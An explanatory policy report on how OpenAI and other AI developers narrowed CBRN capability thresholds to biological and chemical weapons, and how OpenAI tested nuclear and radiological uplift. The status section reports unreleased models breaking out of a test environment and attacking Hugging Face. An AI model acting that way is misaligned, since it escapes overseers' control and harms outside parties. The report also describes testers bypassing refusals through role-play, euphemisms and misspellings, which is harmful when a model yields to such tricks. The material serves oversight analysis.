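# How AI developers' 2025 safety frameworks narrowed CBRN thresholds to biological and chemical weapons

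## What CBRN thresholds are and how they can be narrowed

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A CBRN threshold is a level of ability at which a model could help someone make or use such a weapon, and at which its developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, their policies for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework with one scale for all four weapon types. In April 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics and kept thresholds only for biological and chemical ones. Some other developers set thresholds only for those two, or only for biology. Others kept the CBRN label but tested mainly for biological risks.

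### How a threshold triggers safeguards

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and a company published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. Most also cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish and follow one.

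To set a threshold, a developer starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. The developer then works out what capability a model would need to make that path possible, and that capability becomes the threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, while OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company checks whether a model has reached a threshold. Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive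 work, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the committee's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

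Most thresholds for weapons rest on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools available without it. Measured uplift therefore depends on which tools are chosen as the baseline. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If a developer instead compared each new model with the previous year's chatbots, every increase could look small while the total grew large. Uplift also depends on who is using the model, since it could help a student a great deal and a specialist hardly at all. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns helping "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known threat. One way to reach its Critical threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

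In a hypothetical example, a developer decides that it will not release a model that gives people with a year of university biology substantial help toward a known biological weapon, unless strong safeguards are in place. It recruits a hundred such people and gives them a harmless laboratory-planning task of similar difficulty. Half of them may use the internet, and the other half may also use a copy of the model without refusal training. The developer has said beforehand that a doubling of the average score would indicate that the model has crossed the threshold. The first group averages 20 points out of 100 and the second 45, so reviewers declare the threshold crossed. The developer delays the release while engineers add filters for dangerous requests, account monitoring and tighter security around the weights.

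Suppose the same model could also give real help to someone building a radiological weapon. The company didn't measure this, because its threshold covered only biology. If the second group had scored 30, the company would have released the model with no added protection against either kind of weapon.

### Where the grouping came from

Armed forces grouped these weapons together long before AI developers did, calling them ABC weapons (atomic, biological, chemical) in the 1940s and 1950s and NBC weapons (nuclear, biological, chemical) from the 1960s. "CBRN" replaced the older terms in the 1990s and caught on around 1998 among officials and analysts planning for terrorism. The R, for "radiological", was added to cover "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

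The grouping is practical for people who respond to attacks. Soldiers and emergency crews may need masks, protective suits, filtered shelters, detectors and decontamination for any of the four weapons, and many countries train the same units to handle all of them. The label reflects what defenders need, so it doesn't imply that the four are equally hard to make or that the same kind of help would enable someone to make each of them.

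The CBRN label entered AI policy in stages during 2023. In July, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to give "significant attention" in testing to several subjects, including "bio, chemical, and radiological risks". The list omitted nuclear weapons without explanation.

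All four types appeared together that October in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a class of powerful AI models partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Its specific provisions, however, leaned toward biology. The section on CBRN threats included the phrase "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and the only outside study it commissioned was on AI and biosecurity. Until the government had written guidance on testing, companies were to report the results of any tests they had run on help with biological weapons; this interim rule did not mention the other three types. The order also set a temporary computing threshold above which developers had to report on their models, and made it a thousand times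 lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Another section addressed nuclear risks by directing the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI, among others.

The same thing happened to the report on AI and CBRN threats that the order required from the Department of Homeland Security. The department finished it in April 2024 and released it in June. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* described it as covering chemical and biological threats, and Axios's *DHS* (2024) described it as a report on biosecurity. The US government was therefore using the term CBRN for work that was mostly about one or two of its four categories well before OpenAI changed its own categories. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional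 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### How the four weapon types differ

Someone trying to acquire a CBRN weapon can fail because they lack knowledge, materials or equipment, or because they are detected. A chatbot most directly affects the first obstacle, lack of knowledge. How much each obstacle matters varies considerably between weapons, and so does the harm each weapon can cause.

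Chemical weapons are old, and much of the basic science behind them is public, but making a usable weapon is harder than learning the science. Governments restrict trade in many of the ingredients, although some have ordinary industrial uses. Producing large quantities takes equipment, space and protection for workers, and purchases or accidents can reveal the effort. Even so, in the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) judged that the material requirements for chemical and biological threats are "not as onerous" as those for radiological and nuclear threats. A chemical attack can injure thousands, but the harm stays close to where the attacker releases the agent because it does not spread from person to person as an infection does.

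With biological weapons, more of the difficulty lies in skill, because handling a pathogen successfully takes practice that written instructions convey poorly. Laws restrict who may hold the most dangerous agents, but much of the equipment is also used in university, hospital and company laboratories. A weapons effort is therefore hard to tell from legitimate research, and the first sign of an attack may be people falling ill. Biological weapons have the widest range of harm of the four CBRN types. Many agents would hurt few people, but OpenAI estimates that a new agent as lethal and transmissible as those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's highest class could cause millions of deaths.

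A radiological weapon is easier to make than a nuclear one because it needs no nuclear explosion. The main obstacles are getting radioactive material, surviving contact with it and moving it past radiation detectors. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a report by a National Academies committee, concludes that terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon because radioactive material is widely used in industry and commerce. The committee judged the risk to life "dramatically lower" than for a nuclear weapon and expected the damage to be mostly economic loss, public fear and uncertainty.

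For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is getting fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium able to sustain an explosive chain reaction. States control almost all of it, along with the weapons and the expertise. The same committee reasoned that a terrorist group would need either a state's help or a failure of that state's controls, and the National Academies consider such a group more likely to seek fissile material than to obtain a finished weapon. Basic facts about weapon design are public, but much of the knowledge needed to build a weapon is classified. Enrichment plants and reactors are big, costly and subject to international inspection. A single weapon used on a city could kill tens of thousands of people, or many more, within a day.

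### Four questions to ask of a framework

A developer can narrow a CBRN threshold in one way without narrowing it in others, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each type of weapon in each framework.

1. Does the developer name the weapon type? In METR's December 2025 comparison, six of the twelve frameworks cover CBRN as a whole. OpenAI and Meta have biological and chemical weapons as a risk area, the Korean company Naver gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse, two smaller developers list only biological weapons, and one company lists none of the four.
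2. Does the wording of a threshold cover it? A type can appear in a framework without any level of ability that would oblige the developer to act.
3. Does the developer test how much its models could help with it? Broad wording has little effect if nobody looks for the ability it describes.
4. Do safeguards block that help? A developer can train a model to refuse questions about a weapon that no threshold mentions.

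Readers can usually determine the first two from the framework's text. The others require more research, mostly in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with their models.

OpenAI's version 2, for example, covers chemical weapons more fully in its wording than in its testing. OpenAI names them, includes them in its thresholds and promises safeguards against them. But it gives priority to tests on biology, where it sees the potential for greater harm, and uses those results as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology might therefore stay below the indicator, though the Safety Advisory Group may weigh other evidence and could catch the difference.

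OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons differently in the same document. It names them but has set no threshold for them. It trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and checks that they do. Refusal tests only show how often a model declines a question, so they cannot replace the missing measurement of how much help a person would get after finding a way around the refusal.

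Even OpenAI's 2023 version, which named all four CBRN categories, emphasized biological and chemical threats. Its High level applied to a model that let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat, and its example of such training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. In explaining that level, OpenAI called for drastic action "especially for biological and chemical risks". A nuclear threat counted equally under the written threshold, but that does not establish whether anyone had tested for one.

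### The main documents by date

- December 2023: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, beta version, with one scale for all four weapon types.
- February 2025: Meta's Frontier AI Framework, with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.
- April 2025: version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.
- May 2025: version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with thresholds for CBRN weapons.
- July 2025: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
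- September 2025: version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and California's Senate Bill 53.
- May 2026: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, on how the company meets the Californian and European rules.

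## OpenAI's April 2025 reclassification of nuclear and radiological risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN as the four risk categories to track. OpenAI described the CBRN category as "model-assisted creation of chemical, biological, radiological, and/or nuclear threats" and gave it one scale with four levels. Sufficient ability to help with any one type of weapon would raise a model's score for the whole category.

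On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. The new version's Tracked Categories, which the company measures for every covered release, are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a new list of Research Categories, which it studies but does not measure against thresholds.

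### The old and new wording

The table paraphrases the levels in each version.

| Level | Beta (December 2023), all four weapon types | Version 2 (April 2025), biological and chemical only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is about as useful as textbooks or a search engine. | No such level |
| Medium | Experts in a relevant advanced field get meaningfully better help toward a known threat. | No such level |
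| High | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field gets meaningfully better help toward a threat, or an expert can develop a new kind of threat. | Novices get meaningful help toward a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. |
| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all can create a known one, or the model, connected to equipment, can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new threat without a human. | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to equipment, can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without a human. |

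OpenAI wrote that it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. Smaller edits narrowed the scale further. OpenAI removed a clause in the beta that rated a model High if it let an expert develop any new kind of threat, even a weak one, which OpenAI had seen as an early sign of catastrophic threats. The automation clause under Critical used to cover every CBRN threat and now covers only biological ones, so a model that could run the whole production of a chemical weapon by itself would not reach Critical on that ground alone.

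In the December 2023 beta, OpenAI said it chose its risk groupings for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list compact. It called its risk levels speculative, and it never claimed that the four weapon types were alike. But it also described the first set of categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. That set included nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI removed in April 2025.

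Under OpenAI's definition of the new Research Category, a model has the relevant ability if it could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat. A model also qualifies if it could help someone secretly develop or acquire a nuclear weapon, or greatly speed up such an effort. Acquiring one presumably includes stealing or buying a finished weapon.

This definition reads a little like a threshold. Unlike the biological and chemical threshold, though, it doesn't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, or which tools to compare the model with, and meeting it wouldn't oblige OpenAI to hold back a release. The "Potential response" OpenAI listed is to heighten safeguards and consider further steps, in consultation with the US government and allowing for the difficulty of handling classified information. For autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and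 keep itself running, the listed response is to make it a Tracked Category. The nuclear and radiological entry doesn't include that step, although OpenAI wrote more generally that research areas might become tracked ones.

### The five criteria for tracking a risk

Version 2 introduced a test for deciding which risks to track. OpenAI, which drew partly on Meta's framework for it, requires a risk to meet all five of these criteria:

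1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
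5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Version 2 kept the beta's economic figure for "severe" harm but changed its human threshold from harm to "many individuals" to thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

OpenAI described the obstacles to building a nuclear or radiological weapon but never said which of the five criteria nuclear or radiological risk fails. It was more explicit about the other areas it moved in the same revision, writing that the threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication were not yet mature enough for tracking, and that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

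The most likely reason for the reclassification is that nuclear and radiological risks are hard to measure. OpenAI wrote that its Research Categories either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Nuclear weapons do direct harm, so only the first description fits. OpenAI's announcement of the change also supports this explanation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", and the research areas as not yet meeting the criteria.

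Other readings are possible. OpenAI's remarks about scarce materials concern whether the path to harm is plausible. The severity of harm from a nuclear weapon is hard to doubt, but a dirty bomb might kill few people and qualify as severe only through economic damage.

The remedy depends on which criterion the category failed. If OpenAI couldn't measure the risk well enough, the danger could be as large as ever, and the company would need testers with the right knowledge and security clearances. If the risk wasn't plausible enough, better tests would change little, and the category should come back only when attackers can get materials more easily. An outsider can't tell from version 2 what evidence would return nuclear weapons to the tracked list.

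Requiring mature tests before tracking a risk is also somewhat circular. An area without good tests stays off the list of tracked risks, so no one has to build those tests in time for a release. OpenAI partly addressed this by promising to invest in rigorous evaluations for every Research Category, alone or with partners, but it set no date.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained the change in one paragraph of version 2. It wrote that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that the information and expertise needed to create a working weapon are "significant, and classified". It also cited physical barriers, listing fissile material, specialized equipment and "ballistics" as examples, without explaining the last term. Given the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment, OpenAI concluded that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully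 studied outside a classified context".

The physical barriers affect how much danger there is, since a chatbot can provide information but not fissile material. Secrecy is a separate argument, because it limits what OpenAI can find out about that danger. A company can write biology questions with outside scientists and grade the answers against published work, but the people who could judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct may not be free to say so. That would be a reason to seek the government's help with testing, but it doesn't indicate that the results would be reassuring. OpenAI did promise to consult "US national security stakeholders" on how best to assess the risks, which suggests that it considered the question open.

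The word "fully" also allows for partial study. A developer can test a model on unclassified nuclear knowledge and treat the result as a rough indicator, just as it can test a model's general laboratory skills without handling a dangerous pathogen.

OpenAI explained its decision on radiological weapons much less fully. It wrote only that its nuclear work "also informs" its efforts on the "related but distinct risks" of radiological weapons. That describes how OpenAI would study these weapons, but not why it removed them from the tracked list and dropped their threshold. The barriers listed in the same paragraph apply to nuclear weapons but not to dirty bombs, which need neither fissile material nor a secret design. OpenAI added that it would put nuclear research first because its analysis suggested nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe.

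The paragraph does not directly compare nuclear and radiological risks with biological and chemical ones. OpenAI had made that comparison seven weeks earlier in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for a tool that searches the web and writes reports. There, OpenAI explained that it focused its CBRN work on chemical and biological threats because this was "the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry". The beta framework was still in force, so the Safety Advisory Group had to rate the tool for CBRN as a whole, and it chose Medium. The section supporting this rating is titled "Chemical and Biological Threat Creation". For this product at least, OpenAI had narrowed the category in practice before it changed the rules.

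The argument from low barriers is a sensible basis for allocating scarce staff and testing time. It is a weaker reason for having no nuclear threshold at all, because a developer can keep a threshold on paper with little effort and run fewer tests against it. In the beta, OpenAI singled out biological and chemical threats for their lighter material requirements but still kept all four types on the scale. Version 2 added the five criteria and the point about classified information, which was not in the beta's definitions or their rationales.

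The beta also set out how OpenAI would change the framework. Teams proposing a change had to send the Safety Advisory Group the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it. The group's chair then passed the case to OpenAI's leadership for a decision, which the board could reverse. The published paragraph on the reclassification contains no evidence against it, and mentions "our analysis" of nuclear and radiological severity without presenting any of that analysis.

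### Duties that lapsed and duties that stayed

The move changed what OpenAI has to do before it releases a model, at least under its own rules.

| Duty in version 2 | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Measure capability for every covered release | Yes | No |
| Hold a release until safeguards are adequate | At High | No threshold |
| Apply safeguards during development | At Critical | No threshold |
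| Publish capability results for major releases | Yes | Summaries of research findings "where feasible" |
| Train models to refuse dangerous requests and test the refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Develop threat models and better tests | Yes | Yes, with no deadline |

Suppose a new model gives far better help with nuclear weapons than its predecessor, while its biology scores stay flat. Under the beta framework, OpenAI would have had to score the model's CBRN risk before adding safeguards. If the score were High, OpenAI could not have released the model until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium.

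Version 2 does not require pre-release tests to look for the improvement. Research staff might notice it in one of the periodic reviews that OpenAI promised for each Research Category. They would report it to the Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend changing the company's practices or the framework, and the leadership could accept or reject the recommendation. The written process does not require OpenAI to delay the release for any of these steps.

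The reclassification also reduced outside scrutiny. Version 2 provides for independent evaluation of tracked capabilities when OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing. For research areas, it mentions partnerships to develop tests but does not provide for outsiders to check a particular model.

The main remaining protection against nuclear and radiological misuse is the refusal training and testing described earlier. For a Tracked Category at High, refusals would be one of several protections. OpenAI would have to identify how severe harm could occur and show that its protections cover each pathway, for instance by testing refusals against determined attempts to bypass them, monitoring accounts, or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI made no such commitment for nuclear and radiological risk.

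The difference matters because people can get past refusals. In the February 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that outside testers had circumvented some of the research tool's refusals with tricks such as role-playing, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings. The card also lists protections that then covered all CBRN weapons, including removing some sensitive material from training data and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI may well have kept these protections for nuclear and radiological topics, but version 2 does not commit it to doing so.

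The changes described above are to OpenAI's written commitments. The practical loss depends on how much OpenAI had actually tested its models for nuclear and radiological assistance before April 2025.

### Reactions to the change

The reclassification drew little protest, even from people who attacked the rest of the document. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had also reviewed the beta, called it "the change I'm fine with" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his long review of the new version. He considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats, thinks a company has to prioritize, and was satisfied that the other types still got their proper share of attention.

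He was much harsher about other changes. He wanted autonomous replication to stay at the top level because models were getting close to it, and he cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence. He was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion. OpenAI had argued that society as a whole must deal with much of the problem of persuasive AI. Mowshowitz replied that no response by society could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He also doubted that such harm would be reversible, since the people who would have to reverse it might already have been persuaded not to.

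Mowshowitz's broader objection is that the framework covers only dangers that OpenAI can name, measure and trace from cause to effect. He thinks it is hopeless to defend only against moves one can lay out in detail, and he argued that a company should track risks long before they become problems. The same reasoning would count against the nuclear change, since OpenAI removed a threshold partly because it could not fully study the risk, but Mowshowitz did not apply it there. He seems to have accepted that change because he trusted that the research would go ahead, which is the part of the arrangement that outsiders are least able to check.

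Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels, which had helped him think about how dangerous a model was. When he reviewed the beta, he placed GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, between Low and Medium for CBRN, but noted that he lacked the information to be sure. With only High and Critical left, a model can become much more capable without its official rating changing.

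*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, mentions the narrowing in a footnote: "I don't have an opinion on this". It says "This seems good" about the new list of Research Categories, which includes nuclear and radiological risks. The post's main worry is that models might undermine their own safeguards. It treats misuse for biological, chemical or cyber attacks as a relatively low-stakes problem while a model stays on the developer's servers, because people would probably misuse it on a small scale first, and the company would notice and could withdraw the model.

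Some of the post's criticisms still apply to the nuclear question. It notes that OpenAI promised to publish results only for Tracked Categories and left unclear whether or when it would measure abilities in the Research Categories. The post is also skeptical of how much any of the wording binds OpenAI. The beta had promised that qualified outsiders would audit the company's evaluations, and according to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI ignored that commitment. If so, dropping the written duty to measure nuclear assistance may have mattered less than the text suggests, because OpenAI might not have fulfilled it.

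Neither reaction is an expert endorsement. Mowshowitz gave the nuclear change one paragraph and AI Lab Watch gave it one sentence. Both were mainly concerned with AI systems that escape human control.

### Status as of December 2026

In the twenty months after the change, OpenAI does not appear to have published any summary of findings from the nuclear and radiological Research Category. It had promised summaries only "where feasible", and much of what a government partner might tell the company would be secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the research program is productive or dormant.

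Version 2 stayed in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules and states that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the newer document lists all four CBRN types among the risks it covers, for legal reasons discussed in a later section.

Cybersecurity concerns created pressure to revise the framework that summer. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Soon afterward, OpenAI found signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, described a two-week pause in some training, tighter isolation of the company's research systems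 and much wider monitoring of its models. The company said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in stronger terms that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI's post does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons. All its reasons for revising the framework concern what models might do on their own or what hackers might do with them.

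The same week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the report and then added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, and described research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

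Those three fields are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson named no leader for nuclear and radiological work, or for any other Research Category. This is weak evidence that nobody leads the nuclear work, because a press statement doesn't list all staff and someone on the biological and chemical side may handle nuclear questions too. But no release depends on the results of nuclear research, so the research relies on someone at the company being assigned to it.

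OpenAI confirmed on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first it had placed at that level. The two conditions it applied come almost word for word from version 2 of the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but the 2025 thresholds were still in use when the first one did. OpenAI set out its new safeguards in blog posts. It had not revised the framework in time even for a risk it measures at every release, and for risks it does not measure, there may be no test result to prompt a revision.

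OpenAI's later post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, covers containing, aligning and monitoring models from training through deployment. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have issued version 3 of its Preparedness Framework, and nuclear and radiological capabilities remain a Research Category.

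## What OpenAI tested on nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI tested whether its models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons before April 2025, but it did not measure uplift. In four system cards from December 2024 to February 2025, the company reported specialists' ratings of their conversations with its models and the models' scores on multiple-choice questions. It reported no trial comparing people who worked with a model to people who worked without one.

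The fullest account of OpenAI's nuclear and radiological testing is the system card (OpenAI, 2024) for o1, its first full-scale "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The card describes expert conversations and two sets of questions.

### Conversations with specialists

Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects tested a pre-mitigation version of o1, meaning one without refusal training. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for experience in industry and government. They learned the beta framework's CBRN levels and took a 20-question quiz to confirm that they understood them. They then held open-ended conversations with the model, looking for steps in weapon development where it could help, and assigned each conversation one of the levels.

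There were 42 conversations, fewer than five per specialist on average. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium. Specialists had at first rated four conversations High, but other experts reviewed them and lowered all four to Low or Medium.

In the beta framework, Medium meant that a model would give experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. The raters thought o1 without its refusals reached that level in about a quarter of the conversations. This is the closest OpenAI came to finding uplift from o1 for these weapons. But the finding depends on judgment, since each specialist had to compare the model mentally with textbooks, search engines and colleagues. To decide whether to rate a conversation High, they also had to imagine how someone with only basic training would have understood the answers.

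Expert conversations have advantages over a written test because a specialist can notice a confident mistake, press a vague answer for detail, and tell whether advice addresses a real difficulty or an easy step. The weakness of this campaign was that only conversations first rated High or above went to further reviewers, who could lower a rating that was too high but never saw a Low that should have been a Medium. OpenAI had good reason to double-check the High ratings, because a High could have held up the release, but it could also have sent the reviewers a sample of the Low ratings.

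The share of Medium ratings is also a poor measure of how often o1 would help an ordinary user, because the specialists were looking for weak spots. For a catastrophic risk, the worst conversation matters more than the average one, and each specialist had only five conversations in which to find it. OpenAI called all its results of this kind a lower bound and noted that its tests might have missed effects that appear when people use a model repeatedly for weeks or months.

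OpenAI combined its results for nuclear and radiological weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the ten Medium conversations concerned dirty bombs. If most did, the specialists mostly found help with a type of weapon that OpenAI's later reasons for the reclassification don't cover.

### The two sets of questions

Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets of questions. The first has 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and emphasizes topics relevant to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The second has 87 harder questions on unclassified but potentially sensitive material. These require expert knowledge, connections between fields, extra calculations, or tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up through practice.

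On the first set, the finished version of o1 beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without the reasoning method, by 20%. On the second set, o1 scored 70%. OpenAI did not state o1's score on the first set in its text, but it later reported that its research tool, deep research, scored 77% on that set, which it described as a 3% gain over o1. If these differences are in percentage points, o1 scored about 74% and GPT-4o about 54%.

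Tests like these are easy to repeat, and every model gets the same questions. Hecla's questions were also unpublished, so a model could not have memorized the answers or looked them up. But picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and the tests include no follow-up questions. OpenAI did not mention a second expert checking the answers.

The company also gave no human baseline for either nuclear set, so readers can't tell whether 70% is better or much worse than a working nuclear engineer would score. For one biology test in the same card, it had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions, which let readers compare o1 with trained people.

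The mix of subjects in the second set makes its score even harder to interpret. Most of the topics concern radiation exposure, dirty bombs, sabotage of nuclear sites, or access to radioactive material from industry and medicine. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are clearly about nuclear weapons. OpenAI published no scores by topic, so a model could score 70% overall and still do poorly on either of those two.

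With 87 questions, small differences in score also mean little. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 87) ≈ 0.096). Deep research later scored 74%, only three or four questions better than o1's 70%. OpenAI acknowledged in the deep research card that its published error ranges reflect variation between a model's attempts at the same questions, and can therefore be too narrow for very small sets.

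### The cards of early 2025

OpenAI used the same question sets again for o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, but repeated the expert campaign only for o3-mini.

| Model and date of card | Expert conversations | 222-question set | 87-question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 42: 32 Low and 10 Medium | 20% above GPT-4o | 70% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 123: 61 Low, 54 Medium, and 8 that reviewers lowered from High to Low or Medium | About the same as o1 | About 10% below o1 |
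| Deep research, February 2025 | None reported | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | None reported | About the same as o3-mini | 9% above GPT-4o |

The second campaign was larger, with 123 conversations by ten experts, as OpenAI (2025) reported in its system card for o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model. Scale, a company that supplies data and human raters to AI developers, recruited the experts. They prepared as the first group had, with training in the risk levels and a 20-question quiz. They rated 54 conversations Medium, and up to eight more may have received that rating after review, which puts the final share between 44% and 50%.

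The share for o1 had been 24%, so o3-mini had apparently given useful help about twice as often. Yet o3-mini did no better than o1 on the first question set and about 10% worse on the second. The experts who tested o3-mini may have rated more generously or asked more productive questions. With twelve conversations each, they also had more time to learn what worked. The version they tested may also explain the difference, since OpenAI wrote that it had actively trained the pre-mitigation o3-mini to be helpful but did not say this about the o1 version. Or the question sets may not measure whatever makes a model useful in conversation. OpenAI did not discuss the difference. To explain it, OpenAI would have needed the same experts to put the same questions to both models.

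Deep research was arguably a better candidate for an expert campaign than either, because it searches the web and combines scattered sources into a report, roughly as someone planning a weapon from public information would need to do. OpenAI gave it only the two question sets. The same card reported that outside experts had probed the tool on 31 scenarios for new biological threats, so OpenAI was still using outside experts but no longer reporting any such work on nuclear or radiological weapons. It did the same with GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model without the o-series reasoning method.

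OpenAI could also no longer use the first question set to tell which recent models were more dangerous. According to the deep research card, every model except GPT-4o scored about the same on it.

OpenAI's conclusion barely changed as the evidence behind it shrank. In all four cards, it wrote that, based on the unclassified information available, it believed the model could not meaningfully help develop radiological or nuclear weapons. For deep research and GPT-4.5, it also cited the difficulty of getting fissile material, but that argument doesn't come from testing the models.

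### Why these tests do not measure uplift

Uplift compares people who use a model with people who don't, and a model's own score on an exam involves neither group.

Suppose a group of physics graduates answers Hecla's 87 questions with ordinary internet access and averages 65%, while a second group that also has the model averages 72%. The uplift on this task is seven points. If the first group had averaged only 30%, the uplift would be 42 points. The model working alone could score 70% in both cases, so its score can't be used to tell a small uplift from a large one. Even a 42-point uplift would only be in answering questions. Someone trying to build a weapon may already know the facts but lack the material, or may have a correct answer but be unable to act on it.

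Knowledge tests are more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming one, because a model that fails basic questions about a subject probably can't guide anyone through it. Once models answer about three-quarters of the questions correctly, the tests can no longer rule out the danger, and OpenAI needed a test closer to the real task to learn more.

A proper trial would have needed a control group, but none of the four cards describes one for nuclear or radiological work. They also don't describe any hands-on exercise, even a harmless stand-in, partly because a company can test laboratory skill on safe microbes but can't easily arrange practice with fissile material. OpenAI could still have given two groups a harmless written planning task and had specialists grade the results without knowing which group had used the model. The grading would have been limited to unclassified matters,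 as the rest of OpenAI's tests were.

### A misleading comparison with chemical and biological weapons

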